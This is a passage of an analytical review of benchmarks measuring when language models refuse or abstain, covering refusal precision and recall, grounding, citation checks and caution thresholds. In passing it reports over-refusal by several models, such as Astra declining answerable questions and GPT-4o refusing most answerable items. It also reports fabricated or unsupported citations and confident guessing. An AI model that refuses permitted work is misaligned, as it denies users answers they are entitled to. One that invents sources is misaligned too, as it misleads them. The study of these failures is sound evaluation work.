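Comparing each model with its own predecessor rules out size and earlier training as explanations, but the comparison covers only two pairs, and varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. A test of the successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, supports the finding. Kirichenko and colleagues found that recall fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably right answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing.

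A system prompt describing when to refuse raised recall for both kinds of model without much loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix a model's inability to reason about uncertainty. But if the prompt alone produced some of the missing refusals, the models must have been able to recognize at least some of those questions as unanswerable.

### Results from 2026 models

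Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain, and came in two versions. The first version included the right answer. The second replaced it with a wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model received both versions three times.

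The table shows six of the models. The last column is calculated from the paper's median scores and is approximate.

| Model | Refused with the right option present | Refused with it removed | Difference | Accuracy of answers with it present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 points | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | 68% |
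| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 58% |

Removing the right option raised the refusal rate by about 5 points on average across the eight models. Only the increases for Astra and Fable were statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models. Precision would be a poor guide here, because it is over 90% for Sol even though Sol answered 98% of the questions that had no right option. Astra's precision is only 54%, barely above the 50% expected from random refusal.

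Astra refused 63% of the intact questions, and Wilcox and colleagues count these refusals as false abstentions. When Astra answered, it was right about 92% of the time (last column), so it was probably refusing questions on which its confidence was low. We can't tell from the labels whether it would have gotten them wrong. Sol chose the right option on about 58% of the intact questions and Astra on about 34%. If Astra could have done at least as well as Sol by answering every question, it refused nearly a quarter of the questions when it could have answered them correctly.

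Removing the right option from Astra's questions raised its refusals by 11 points and its wrong answers by about 23. The model often picked the right option when it was present, but when that option was missing, it often picked a wrong one instead of refusing. A model that chooses by ruling out the least likely options would behave this way. Flawed questions could also contribute, since language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

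*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests how models use tools to analyze satellite images, better measures how well current models recognize unanswerable questions. It includes 12 questions that can't be answered from the available evidence, each asked three times. Astra refused in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. But on questions that ask the model to recognize something, Astra refused in 38.8% of runs and Opus in 4.2%. Astra declined 25 of these questions every time, but at least 12 of them were answerable, because Opus answered those 12 correctly every time.

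Those 12 questions clearly had answers, but we still don't know whether Astra would have answered them correctly or made errors if it hadn't refused. It usually refused after only a couple of tool calls and without viewing an image, so it might well have answered more of them correctly if it had looked.

### Questions that this model can't answer

For questions with known answers, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, collect forced answers in two passes, as Pan and colleagues do, and then calculate two shares. The first is the share of all would-be errors that the system intercepted by refusing. The second is the share of all would-be right answers that it kept by answering. In the example with 100 questions, the system would have gotten 40 wrong and refused 22 of those. It would have gotten 60 right and answered 52 of those. This gives

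$$\frac{22}{40} = 55\%, \qquad \frac{52}{60} = 86.7\%, \qquad 0.55 + 0.867 - 1 = 0.417.$$

The last number, the sum minus 1, is the refusal rate on questions the system would have got wrong minus the refusal rate on those it would have got right (55% minus 13.3%). It is the same difference as in the paired tests, but uses forced answers instead of labels. A system that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0. Refusing 30 questions at random would also score 0 on average, because it would refuse 30% of the would-be errors and keep 70% of the right answers.

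This makes the score easier to interpret than refusal precision. If a model that gets 90% of questions wrong refuses at random, its expected refusal precision is 90%, but its expected score here is 0. However, the score depends on how often a system refuses. If the system in the example refused only 10 questions, all of which it would have gotten wrong, it would intercept 25% of the errors and lose no right answers. Its score would be 0.25, lower than the cautious version's 0.417. So this score, too, should be compared at matched coverage.

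Zong and colleagues use it to test I-CALM, a prompt that asks a model to state its confidence and tells it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0.4. Answering then has a higher expected score than refusing only when the model is more than 70% confident. The prompt also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

The next table compares I-CALM with two alternatives on PopQA, which emphasizes obscure facts. One is a prompt that tells the model to reply "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The other is a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set so that the system answers as many questions as it does with I-CALM.

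| Model | Method | Answered | Selective risk | Errors intercepted | Right answers kept | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" prompt | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini | Threshold | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Threshold | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.328 |
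| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | Threshold | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.275 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.490 |

For GPT-5 mini, the "I don't know" prompt is the worst of the three methods at selecting which questions to refuse, and it loses more than half of the right answers. An evaluator who looked only at selective risk would still have picked it, because its selective risk is the lowest.

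Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves the score over a simple threshold by an average of 28.7% across three models. The score fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so the evidence that I-CALM beats the threshold comes mostly from Llama, the weakest of the three.

### How stable is what a model knows?

Because a model's forced answers vary from run to run, even the best choice of refusals can score well below 1. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50. The best a system can do is refuse only the harder 50. On average, it then intercepts 35 of 40 errors and keeps 45 of 60 right answers, for a score of 0.625. The remaining 0.375 is due to luck, which no system could predict. By asking each question several times, an evaluator could estimate the model's chances and how much of the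 shortfall is due to luck.

The prompt also affects how much a model appears to know. Based on the published figures, and counting forced answers for refused questions, we calculate that Llama would have gotten about 69% of the questions wrong with a plain prompt and about 73% wrong with I-CALM. It could answer some questions correctly with one prompt but not the other, and refusing those questions when it would get them wrong looks like good judgment. If all of the difference came from refused questions, using the plain prompt as the standard would lower Llama's I-CALM score from 0.490 to about 0.38, which is still above the threshold but by much less. For GPT-5 mini and Gemini, the two prompts differ by only about one percentage point.

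Prompts have a far larger effect on how often models refuse. The "I don't know" prompt reduced the share of questions answered from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, from almost 100% to 70% for Gemini, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama. Llama would have gotten about 30% of the questions right, so we can infer almost nothing about what it knows from its refusals under this prompt.

### What an option to refuse changes

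Multiple-choice tests can offer refusal as one of the options. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this option on medical questions, using four versions of each. Two versions kept the question intact, and two lacked a key fact that GPT-4.1-mini had chosen and removed. In each pair, only one version included the option to abstain.

Answers from the versions without an option to abstain can serve as approximate forced answers. On AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 45.9% of the intact questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it refused 56.4% of all the questions and got 24.9% right, so its accuracy on the ones it answered rose to 57.1%. If the option changed only which questions the model answered, its refusals caught 65% of the errors but also removed 46% of the right answers. The resulting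 score of 0.20 is better than random.

Removing the key fact raised this model's refusal rate only from 56.4% to 65.9%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a much larger effect, lowering its refusal rate on intact questions to 17.4%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o never abstained in the AMBOSS runs, even with the fact missing. The basic prompt may partly explain this, since it stated that one option was correct and asked the model to do its best to select it.

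Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain increases a model's uncertainty far more than removing a fact from the question does. They measure uncertainty by how many answer options a list must include to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. But adding an option can lengthen the list by itself. For GPT-4.1-nano, the average list in one setting grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71, which suggests that the list contained every option both times. Longer lists are therefore weak evidence that the option to abstain made models more aware of their limits.

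The researchers also had people review a small sample of 49 questions with a fact removed. The reviewers judged refusal appropriate for 38, but thought a clinician could still answer the other 11, more than a fifth of the sample, with confidence. Any test that creates unanswerable questions automatically may therefore include some that can be answered.

The models in this sample, all from the Qwen family, refused 5 of the 38 unanswerable questions and 2 of the 11 answerable ones, which gives a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 13.2%. Machcha and colleagues take this to mean that the models rarely refuse unnecessarily but often fail to refuse when they should. The 33 missed refusals support the claim about failing to refuse well, but the results don't show that unnecessary refusals are rare. The models refused 18% of the answerable questions, compared with 13.2% of the unanswerable ones,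 and refusing at random would have had an expected precision of 78%. Seven refusals are too few to tell whether the models chose better or worse than chance.

### Why one confidence score misses bad questions

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a system that refuses whenever its confidence is low covers both reasons for refusing. He used five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. He sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer. He then compared the model's confidence in its answer, based on word probabilities, with the score from a probe he had trained to recognize unanswerable questions from the model's internal activity before it answered.

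These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, on a standardized scale.

| Question | Confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and from answers to unanswerable questions, but it hardly distinguishes between the last two groups. The answerability score identifies the unanswerable questions, though it is almost the same for right and wrong answers. The pattern was similar for the other four models. A classifier based on confidence detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, while the probe reached 0.97 to 0.99.

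Wagner retrained the probe without any wrongly answered questions, and it still grouped them with the correctly answered ones. Its similar scores for right and wrong answers therefore don't seem to come only from the original training, which labeled both "answerable".

The probe's near-perfect results on SelfAware are weaker evidence than they look, because the dataset's two kinds of question come from different sources, and a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. There, a classifier using only word choice scored 0.59, the trained probe 0.69 to 0.73, and the confidence classifier 0.50 to 0.58. The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether the premise was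 false scored 0.67 at best.

This weakness matters when a developer tries to fix the problem with a prompt. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering it. The model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones, in one case denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so it didn't distinguish between them.

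When Wagner gave Llama this instruction only for the questions that the probe found most suspicious, it challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. His test had equal numbers of each, so the share of challenges aimed at false premises rose from 56% to 75%, although he describes this as roughly tripling their precision. The difference between the two challenge rates, which is a fairer measure, rose from 17 percentage points to 28.

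Current frontier models are much larger than these and may judge questions better. Wagner also didn't test semantic entropy, which detected wrong answers better than word probabilities did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. His result is therefore strongest against the simplest confidence scores. To address the problem, Wagner sets a separate threshold on each score, which also lets him certify separate limits on wrong answers and on answers to unanswerable questions.

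Tests also need to score unanswerable questions separately from answerable ones the model would get wrong. Suppose an evaluator adds 20 unanswerable questions to the example with 100 questions, and the cautious version refuses 5 of them. Any answer to these questions is an error, so there are now 60 would-be errors, of which the system prevents 27, or 45%. That figure combines a 55% refusal rate on the answerable questions the model would have gotten wrong with a 25% rate on the unanswerable ones. Raising the confidence threshold might increase the first rate a good deal and barely change the second.

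## How is the effect of grounding separated from the effect of refusing?

A model's error rate can fall for two reasons when a developer gives it documents. The model may find answers it didn't know, or it may refuse more often because the documents lack what it needs. A developer who sees only the total drop in errors can't tell whether to work next on the documents or on the refusal rule.

### Four versions of one system

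An evaluator can separate the effects of two changes by testing every combination of them. In the example with 100 questions, the system that always answers and the cautious version both work from memory. Suppose the evaluator builds two more versions that receive sources, one that must answer and one that may refuse. All four versions use the same model, the same questions and otherwise the same prompt.

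| | Must answer | May refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | 60 right, 40 wrong | 52 right, 18 wrong, 30 refused |
| **With sources** | 76 right, 24 wrong | 72 right, 6 wrong, 22 refused |

The left column isolates the effect of grounding, because neither version in it can refuse. Adding sources turns 16 wrong answers into right ones. The top row isolates the effect of refusing without sources. Refusing prevents 22 errors there but loses 8 right answers. In the bottom row, where both versions have sources, refusing prevents 18 errors and loses 4 right answers.

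With both changes, errors fall from 40 to 6, a drop of 34. The separate effects add up to 38 (16 from grounding plus 22 from refusing), and the difference of 4 is the interaction between them. The cautious version would have refused some of the questions that the sources fix, so the two changes partly prevent the same errors. Grounding therefore accounts for 16 of the 34 if the developer adds it first, and for 12 if the system could already refuse. An evaluator who tested only the top left and bottom right versions would find the drop of 34 but couldn't divide it between the two changes.

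Whether grounding and refusing seem to help or hinder each other depends on whether prevented errors are measured as a count or a percentage. Refusing prevents fewer errors with sources than without (18 compared with 22), but a larger share of the errors that would otherwise occur (75% compared with 55%).

The two versions that must answer also show how the model answers the questions it refuses when allowed to. Refusal precision was 82% with sources (18 of the 22 refusals prevented an error) and 73% from memory. This assumes that permission to refuse didn't change any of the other answers.

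Published comparisons often leave out one of the four combinations of retrieval and permission to refuse. Cao's main test of L2R included plain GPT-3.5, retrieval, and retrieval with permission to refuse, but not GPT-3.5 working from memory with permission to refuse. The combinations matter because the effect of refusal training can depend on retrieval. In Wei and colleagues' tests of Llama on CRAG, this training slightly lowered the share of right answers without retrieved text but raised it with retrieved text.

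Grounding can combine two changes, since a developer may supply a text and also tell the model to use only that text. To separate their effects, an evaluator needs another version that receives the text but may also use what it learned in training.

### What the sources contain

The results also depend on whether the sources contain the answer. If every document contains it, every refusal is a mistake and a system that never refuses looks best, whereas a system that refuses everything looks best if no document does. An evaluator should therefore ask the same questions with several kinds of source. The table assumes that the operator wants answers only from the sources.

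| Sources | What the system should do | Failure that this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Answer | Over-refusal, or missing an answer that is there |
| Partial | Refuse, or give only the part that the text supports | Filling the gap with a guess |
| Irrelevant | Refuse | Treating text on a similar topic as evidence |
| Contradictory | Report the conflict | Picking one side without saying so |
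| None | Refuse | Falling back on memory |

If the system may also use its memory, it should answer in the case shown in the last row whenever it knows the answer. The evaluator has to decide whether to allow memory before grading, because that rule can determine whether a reply counts as correct.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

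The plausible answer doesn't have to be true, so a text containing a mistake can be sufficient. A program can therefore label texts as sufficient or insufficient while a system is running, without the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Labels based on whether the text contained the known right answer matched on only 81%.

Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to sort the questions in three datasets by whether the accompanying text was sufficient to answer them. In Musique, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions, even though the dataset itself supplies the passages. An evaluator who assumed that the passages contained the answers would have counted every refusal to answer those questions as a mistake.

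The larger models in the study (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did very well when the text was sufficient to answer the question. When it wasn't, they gave wrong answers more often than they refused. Two smaller models, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often made errors or refused even when the text was sufficient.

Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would still be a poor rule, because the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Memory doesn't explain all of these correct answers, since models still got many right after the researchers removed the questions that models could answer without any text. A partial text can supply one step that a model lacks, and the model can fill in the rest from what it already knows.

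Joren and colleagues trained a small separate model to decide when to answer, using the sufficiency label and the main model's confidence. This raised the share of given answers that were right by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The improvement appeared for most levels of coverage, so it didn't come only from answering fewer questions. Training Mistral 3 on sufficiency labels worked less well because it could make the model refuse more and answer fewer questions correctly.

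### Damaging the text on purpose

Passages that naturally lack the information needed to answer a question differ from sufficient ones in other ways too, including how hard their questions are. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by starting with 100 questions that all the leading models it tested answered correctly from an intact passage. Language models then altered the question or the passage using one of 176 procedures. If a model answered the original correctly but errs on the altered version, the alteration is the likely cause.

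The recipes introduce six kinds of defect: ambiguous wording, a contradiction, a missing fact, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle. Each comes in three strengths. The mildest leaves the question answerable, so a system that refuses whenever something looks odd loses points. The test has 1,600 items with a single document and another 1,506 with several documents, which draw on a different set of 100 questions. Muhamed and colleagues kept an item only if every checking model approved it. A human expert then accepted 93% of a sample from the first set and 88% from the second.

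None of the more than 30 models did well. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with a single document, 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, at 47.4%. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning helped.

These scores count a refusal as correct only if the model also correctly identifies what is wrong with the passage. If the model reports a missing fact when the passage contradicts itself, the refusal counts as wrong, even though the model gave the user no false answer. The scores therefore don't measure how often the models answered when they should have refused.

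GPT-4o's results with a single document separate the two skills. It answered only 4.3% of the items it should have refused, which alone would make it look very reliable, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Its refusal rates on the two kinds of items therefore differ by less than 36 percentage points. When it refused, it often named the wrong defect.

The test also fails a model that answers correctly from memory after an alteration has removed the relevant fact, because the passage no longer supports the answer. This suits an operator who wants answers only from approved text, but not someone who just wants a true answer.

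### A literature assistant with and without its papers

The study of sufficient context does not establish whether weak sources cause models to answer when they should refuse, because the models might also have guessed without any text. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) compare models with and without retrieved text on the same questions. They built Munin, an assistant that a research group can run on its own computers to answer questions from its own collection of papers.

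Munin wraps an open model in a harness, a program that lets the model search a collection of papers, read them in full and use about 45 tools. The tool that reads papers must quote a sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. The main test has 199 multiple-choice biology questions whose source papers are all in the collection. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

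| Version | Right | Wrong | Refused | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 77 | 114 | 8 | 96.0% | 59.7% |
| With the top five search results | 42 | 58 | 99 | 50.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness, local papers only | 132 | 12 | 55 | 72.4% | 8.3% |
| Harness with web access | 174 | 10 | 15 | 92.5% | 5.4% |

The top five search results were abstracts, which often lack the detail needed to answer a question. With these abstracts, the model's refusals rose from 8 to 99. It gave 56 fewer wrong answers and 35 fewer right ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 54 wrong ones, so the model chose what to refuse little better than chance.

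An older model, Qwen3.6, behaved the same way. Its refusal rate rose from 23% to 75%, and it gave 54 fewer wrong answers, when about 52 fewer would be expected by chance. Insufficient text can therefore make a model refuse too much as well as too little. Joren and colleagues tested older models with different prompts, and either difference could explain the contrast.

With the full harness, Qwen3.8 gave 97 more right answers and 104 fewer wrong ones than it did alone. Refusing explains little of this. The harness refused only 15 questions and got 10 wrong, so at least 89 of the model's 114 original errors must have become right answers. (The paper's text says that the harness reduced the share of unanswered questions on both Qwen models, but its own results show refusals by Qwen3.8 rising from 4.0% to 7.5%.)

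The same harness had a different effect on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. Right answers rose from 81 to 112, wrong ones fell from 87 to 13, and refusals rose from 6 to 68. Refusing probably accounts for much of the fall in errors. From the selective risks alone, 51.8% without the harness and 10.4% with it, a reader might assume that gpt-oss improved in the same way as Qwen.

### What the harness results can't attribute

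These counts show how much of the gain could have come from refusing, but not which part of the harness improved the answers. The full harness adds search, full papers, repeated attempts, web access and the rule about quotations to the model. It also uses different sampling settings, which control the randomness in the model's choice of words. The gain of 49 percentage points in accuracy is the combined effect of all these differences.

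Every version of the harness was also allowed to refuse, so there are no forced answers to show what its refusals prevented. The harness gives no confidence scores, so an evaluator can't trace a risk–coverage curve or match its coverage to another system's. Fischer and colleagues could fill these gaps by running the harness without permission to refuse, and by giving the model alone the same sampling settings as the harness and an explicit option to refuse.

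The effect of web access is easier to isolate. Turning it on reduced Qwen3.8's refusals and raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 87.4%. The model correctly answered 41 of the 55 questions it had refused without web access.

In another test, Fischer and colleagues took 50 questions that each depended on a single paper, turned off web access, and asked each question with the paper in the collection and again with it removed. Everything else stayed the same.

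| Model | Right, paper present | Right, paper removed | Refused, paper present | Refused, paper removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64% | 4% | 30% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8 | 54% | 4% | 42% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 4% | 34% | 80% |

Qwen3.8 answered 27 of the questions correctly with the paper present. With the paper removed, it refused 24 of those 27, got 2 right and got 1 wrong. This is good evidence that its answers depended on the papers, especially since the same model attempted 96% of the questions when working alone on the main test.

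The harness refused 92% of the questions when the paper was removed, but it also refused 42% when the paper was available. Removing the paper therefore added 50 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the rest of the 92% reflects how often the system refuses even with the paper. Some of the refusals with the paper available may have been failures to find it, and others may have come from too much caution.

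The last test consists of 100 requests about papers that don't exist. Eighty give a made-up DOI (the identifier that a publisher assigns to a paper), and 20 describe an invented paper by its title and claim. With the harness, Qwen3.8 declined all 100 requests, Qwen3.6 declined 98, and gpt-oss-20b declined 72. Another 20 of gpt-oss-20b's runs ended without a reply. Fischer and colleagues report no fabricated citation of a local paper in any of the 300 runs.

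This result is weaker than it sounds. Like the test with invented species, this test can't detect over-refusal. The models also didn't take it without the harness, so it is unknown how much the harness helped. The scoring was also lenient. In 13 of its 100 correct refusals, Qwen3.8 cited a real paper from the collection, and the scorer counted these as correct because they also contained refusal wording. The researchers read only four of these 13 to check whether the model had offered the paper as related work or as the paper requested.

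### Truth, real sources and support

An answer with a citation can be false, cite a source that doesn't exist, or cite a real source that doesn't support it. Ruling out one of these errors doesn't rule out the others. L2R's knowledge base contained an entry saying that Lima is always cloudy, so an answer based on it would have been false even though a real source supported it. Conversely, Qwen3.8 got 39% of the Munin questions right without any sources.

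Fischer and colleagues describe a case that is particularly hard to catch. A model produces a DOI that looks right but belongs to a different paper, then reads that paper and quotes it accurately. Most people wouldn't notice from the DOI alone that it isn't the paper the user asked about.

Munin's results also show that models with similar accuracy can differ in how well retrieved passages support their answers. With the full harness, the two Qwen models were 86.9% and 87.4% accurate. On average, retrieved passages supported 62.7% of the claims in a Qwen3.6 answer but only 54.0% in a Qwen3.8 answer, according to a checking model. Both support figures are probably too low, because the checker looked at one passage at a time and gave no credit to claims that combined several.

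*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether a reference is real and whether it supports the claim. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and coding. In each conversation, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The prompts require citations for factual claims.

A judge model picks out individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference fails or the source doesn't support it. For coding, the judge instead looks for invented packages and functions and grades the response as a whole. To save money, the researchers tested only 100 opening questions in each of the other three domains, but all 200 on coding. The table gives the hallucination rates for two models with and without web search.

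| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medical questions, and the coding rate rose slightly. For GPT-5.2, search halved the coding rate and slightly raised the legal rate. The averages also mix two units, since the coding figures are shares of responses and the others are shares of claims. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the differences between domains are now more useful than the averages.

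For research questions, Fan and colleagues report failed references and unsupported content separately. With search, the share of Opus's claims with a failed reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A claim can fail both checks. Combining these figures with the overall rates gives the following approximate split.

| Model, research questions | Real reference, claim supported | Real reference, claim unsupported | Failed reference |
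|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 45% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 25% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 47% | 46% | 6% |

Search removed most of the failed references for both models. It also halved how often Opus cited a real source that didn't support its claim, but it hardly changed the rate for GPT-5.2, which still did this almost half the time. With search, the two models would have scored about equally on a test that checked only whether references existed.

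A model may get more of its claims supported by choosing sources that are easier to access, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Opus reads its sources more carefully. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

The benchmark also can't show how much of the improvement came from refusing. Its hallucination rate divides bad claims by all the claims the judge could check, and a refusal contains none. Fan and colleagues sample up to five claims from each response, so a response with more than five claims counts no more than one with five. But a model that makes one safe claim and declines to say more still gets a perfect score for that response. The drop from 60.0% to 30.2% is therefore closer to a fall in selective risk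 than to a fall in errors per question, and there is no matching coverage figure.

Asking for references can also create errors that persist. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later in the conversation, because the model could see its earlier replies. On questions that required citations, hallucination rates generally rose from turn to turn, so a test with one question per conversation may underestimate the rate in longer conversations.

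In a separate short-answer test, Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to ask models about obscure real artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models declined more questions about the invented items and made more errors about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains a little information about real items, which may be enough to prompt a guess. If so, the invented papers made the Munin test easier than obscure real papers missing from the collection would have.

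### How three benchmarks score a refusal

Three well-known ways of scoring grounded systems, FACTS Grounding, CRAG and Trust-Score, treat refusals differently.

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, gives a model a long document and asks it to fulfill a request using only that document. Judge models first check whether the response fulfills the request, then whether the document supports everything in it. A response has to pass both checks, so refusing scores the same as making something up. This makes sense when the document contains what the user needs, but such a test can't show whether a model would refuse if that information were missing.

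CRAG, the factual benchmark that Wei and colleagues used, subtracts one point for each wrong answer in its automatic scoring. It scores whether the answer is true, not whether the retrieved text supports it, so a correct answer from memory earns full credit.

The FACTS and CRAG rules rank the two versions with sources in the 100-question example in opposite orders. If the documents also support every right answer, the version that must answer scores 76 under the FACTS rule and the one that may refuse scores 72. Under CRAG's rule, they score 52 and 66, respectively.

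The published FACTS scores might also isolate the effect of sources, because the wider suite tests models with supplied documents, from memory and with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists the results.

| Model | Supplied document | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
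| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The 43-point gap between Claude's scores from memory and with search doesn't measure what search added, because the columns use different sets of questions. Claude's low score from memory may also partly reflect refusals, since the same model declined about a third of the questions in Kalai and colleagues' test on SimpleQA.

Trust-Score, which Song, Sim and colleagues proposed in 2024, accounts for what the retrieved documents contain. It averages three measures: whether the system refuses when the documents don't contain the answer, whether its answers are correct, and whether its citations support them. The measure of correctness counts only the parts of the right answer that the documents contain, so a fact that the model recalls from memory doesn't raise the score.

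The refusal measure is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing and one for answering. (An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) Suppose the documents in the 100-question example lack the answer to 20 questions. The version that may refuse declines 18 of those and 4 of the other 80. Its refusals have a precision of 18/22 and a recall of 18/20, and its 78 answers include 76 of the 80 questions that it should have answered. The measure is then

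$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\cdot 18}{22+20} + \frac{2\cdot 76}{78+80}\right) \approx 0.91.$$

The version that must answer scores 0 on refusing and 0.89 on answering, an average of 0.44. A system that refused everything would average less, about 0.17, because it would miss all 80 questions that could be answered from the documents.

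## Can an operator set how cautious the system is?

The comparisons so far test each system only at its existing setting. An operator who runs the same system in a pharmacy and in a quiz app needs a different setting for each, and needs to know that changing the setting has the intended effect. To test this, evaluators ask the same questions at several settings. They check that coverage changes in the right direction and that the error rate among the answers stays within the limit the operator requested.

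A request for caution usually implies such a limit. If a system answers only when it is more than 75% sure, and its confidence is accurate, then more than 75% of its answers are right and selective risk stays below 25%. In general, a confidence threshold of $t$ implies an error limit of $1-t$.

A system that refused at random would pass the first two checks, and one that refused nearly everything would pass the third, so the test needs all three and must include coverage at each setting.

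### Moving a confidence threshold

Raising a confidence threshold can't increase coverage, since it only removes answers. An operator who wants 30% coverage can run the system on typical questions and pick the score that 30% of the answers exceed, without knowing which answers are right. Meeting an error limit is harder, because the scores then have to match how often the answers are right.

Terven and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which allow error rates of up to 35% and 15%. When they used Qwen3-14B's raw P(True) score, 35.7% of the answers were wrong across the two settings, above even the looser limit. They then calibrated the score, using 500 questions with known answers to convert each raw score into a more accurate probability. Calibration kept the answers in the same order (AUROC stayed at 0.779), but the filter now met both limits.

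It met the stricter one by answering almost nothing. Coverage fell from 40.2% at the lower threshold to 0.1% at the higher one, because the calibrated score almost never exceeded 0.85. The learned selector gave the operator a more useful dial. Its coverage fell from about 41% to 20.9% and its selective risk from 16.2% to 11.3%, within both limits. (On NQ-Open, whose questions played no part in the calibration, the selector exceeded both limits, with risks of 45.7% and 33.8%.)

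### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Operators who can't see a model's scores can still tell the model how heavily errors are penalized. Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a line to each question stating that a refusal would earn 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. By the formula derived earlier, these credits correspond to error penalties of 1, 3 and 9. For a penalty of 0, they used the line to tell the model to make its best guess.

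With one exception, the models refused more often as the stated credit rose, as intended. The instruction to guess also worked. Claude Opus 4.5 refused about a third of the questions without scoring instructions, and telling it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%.

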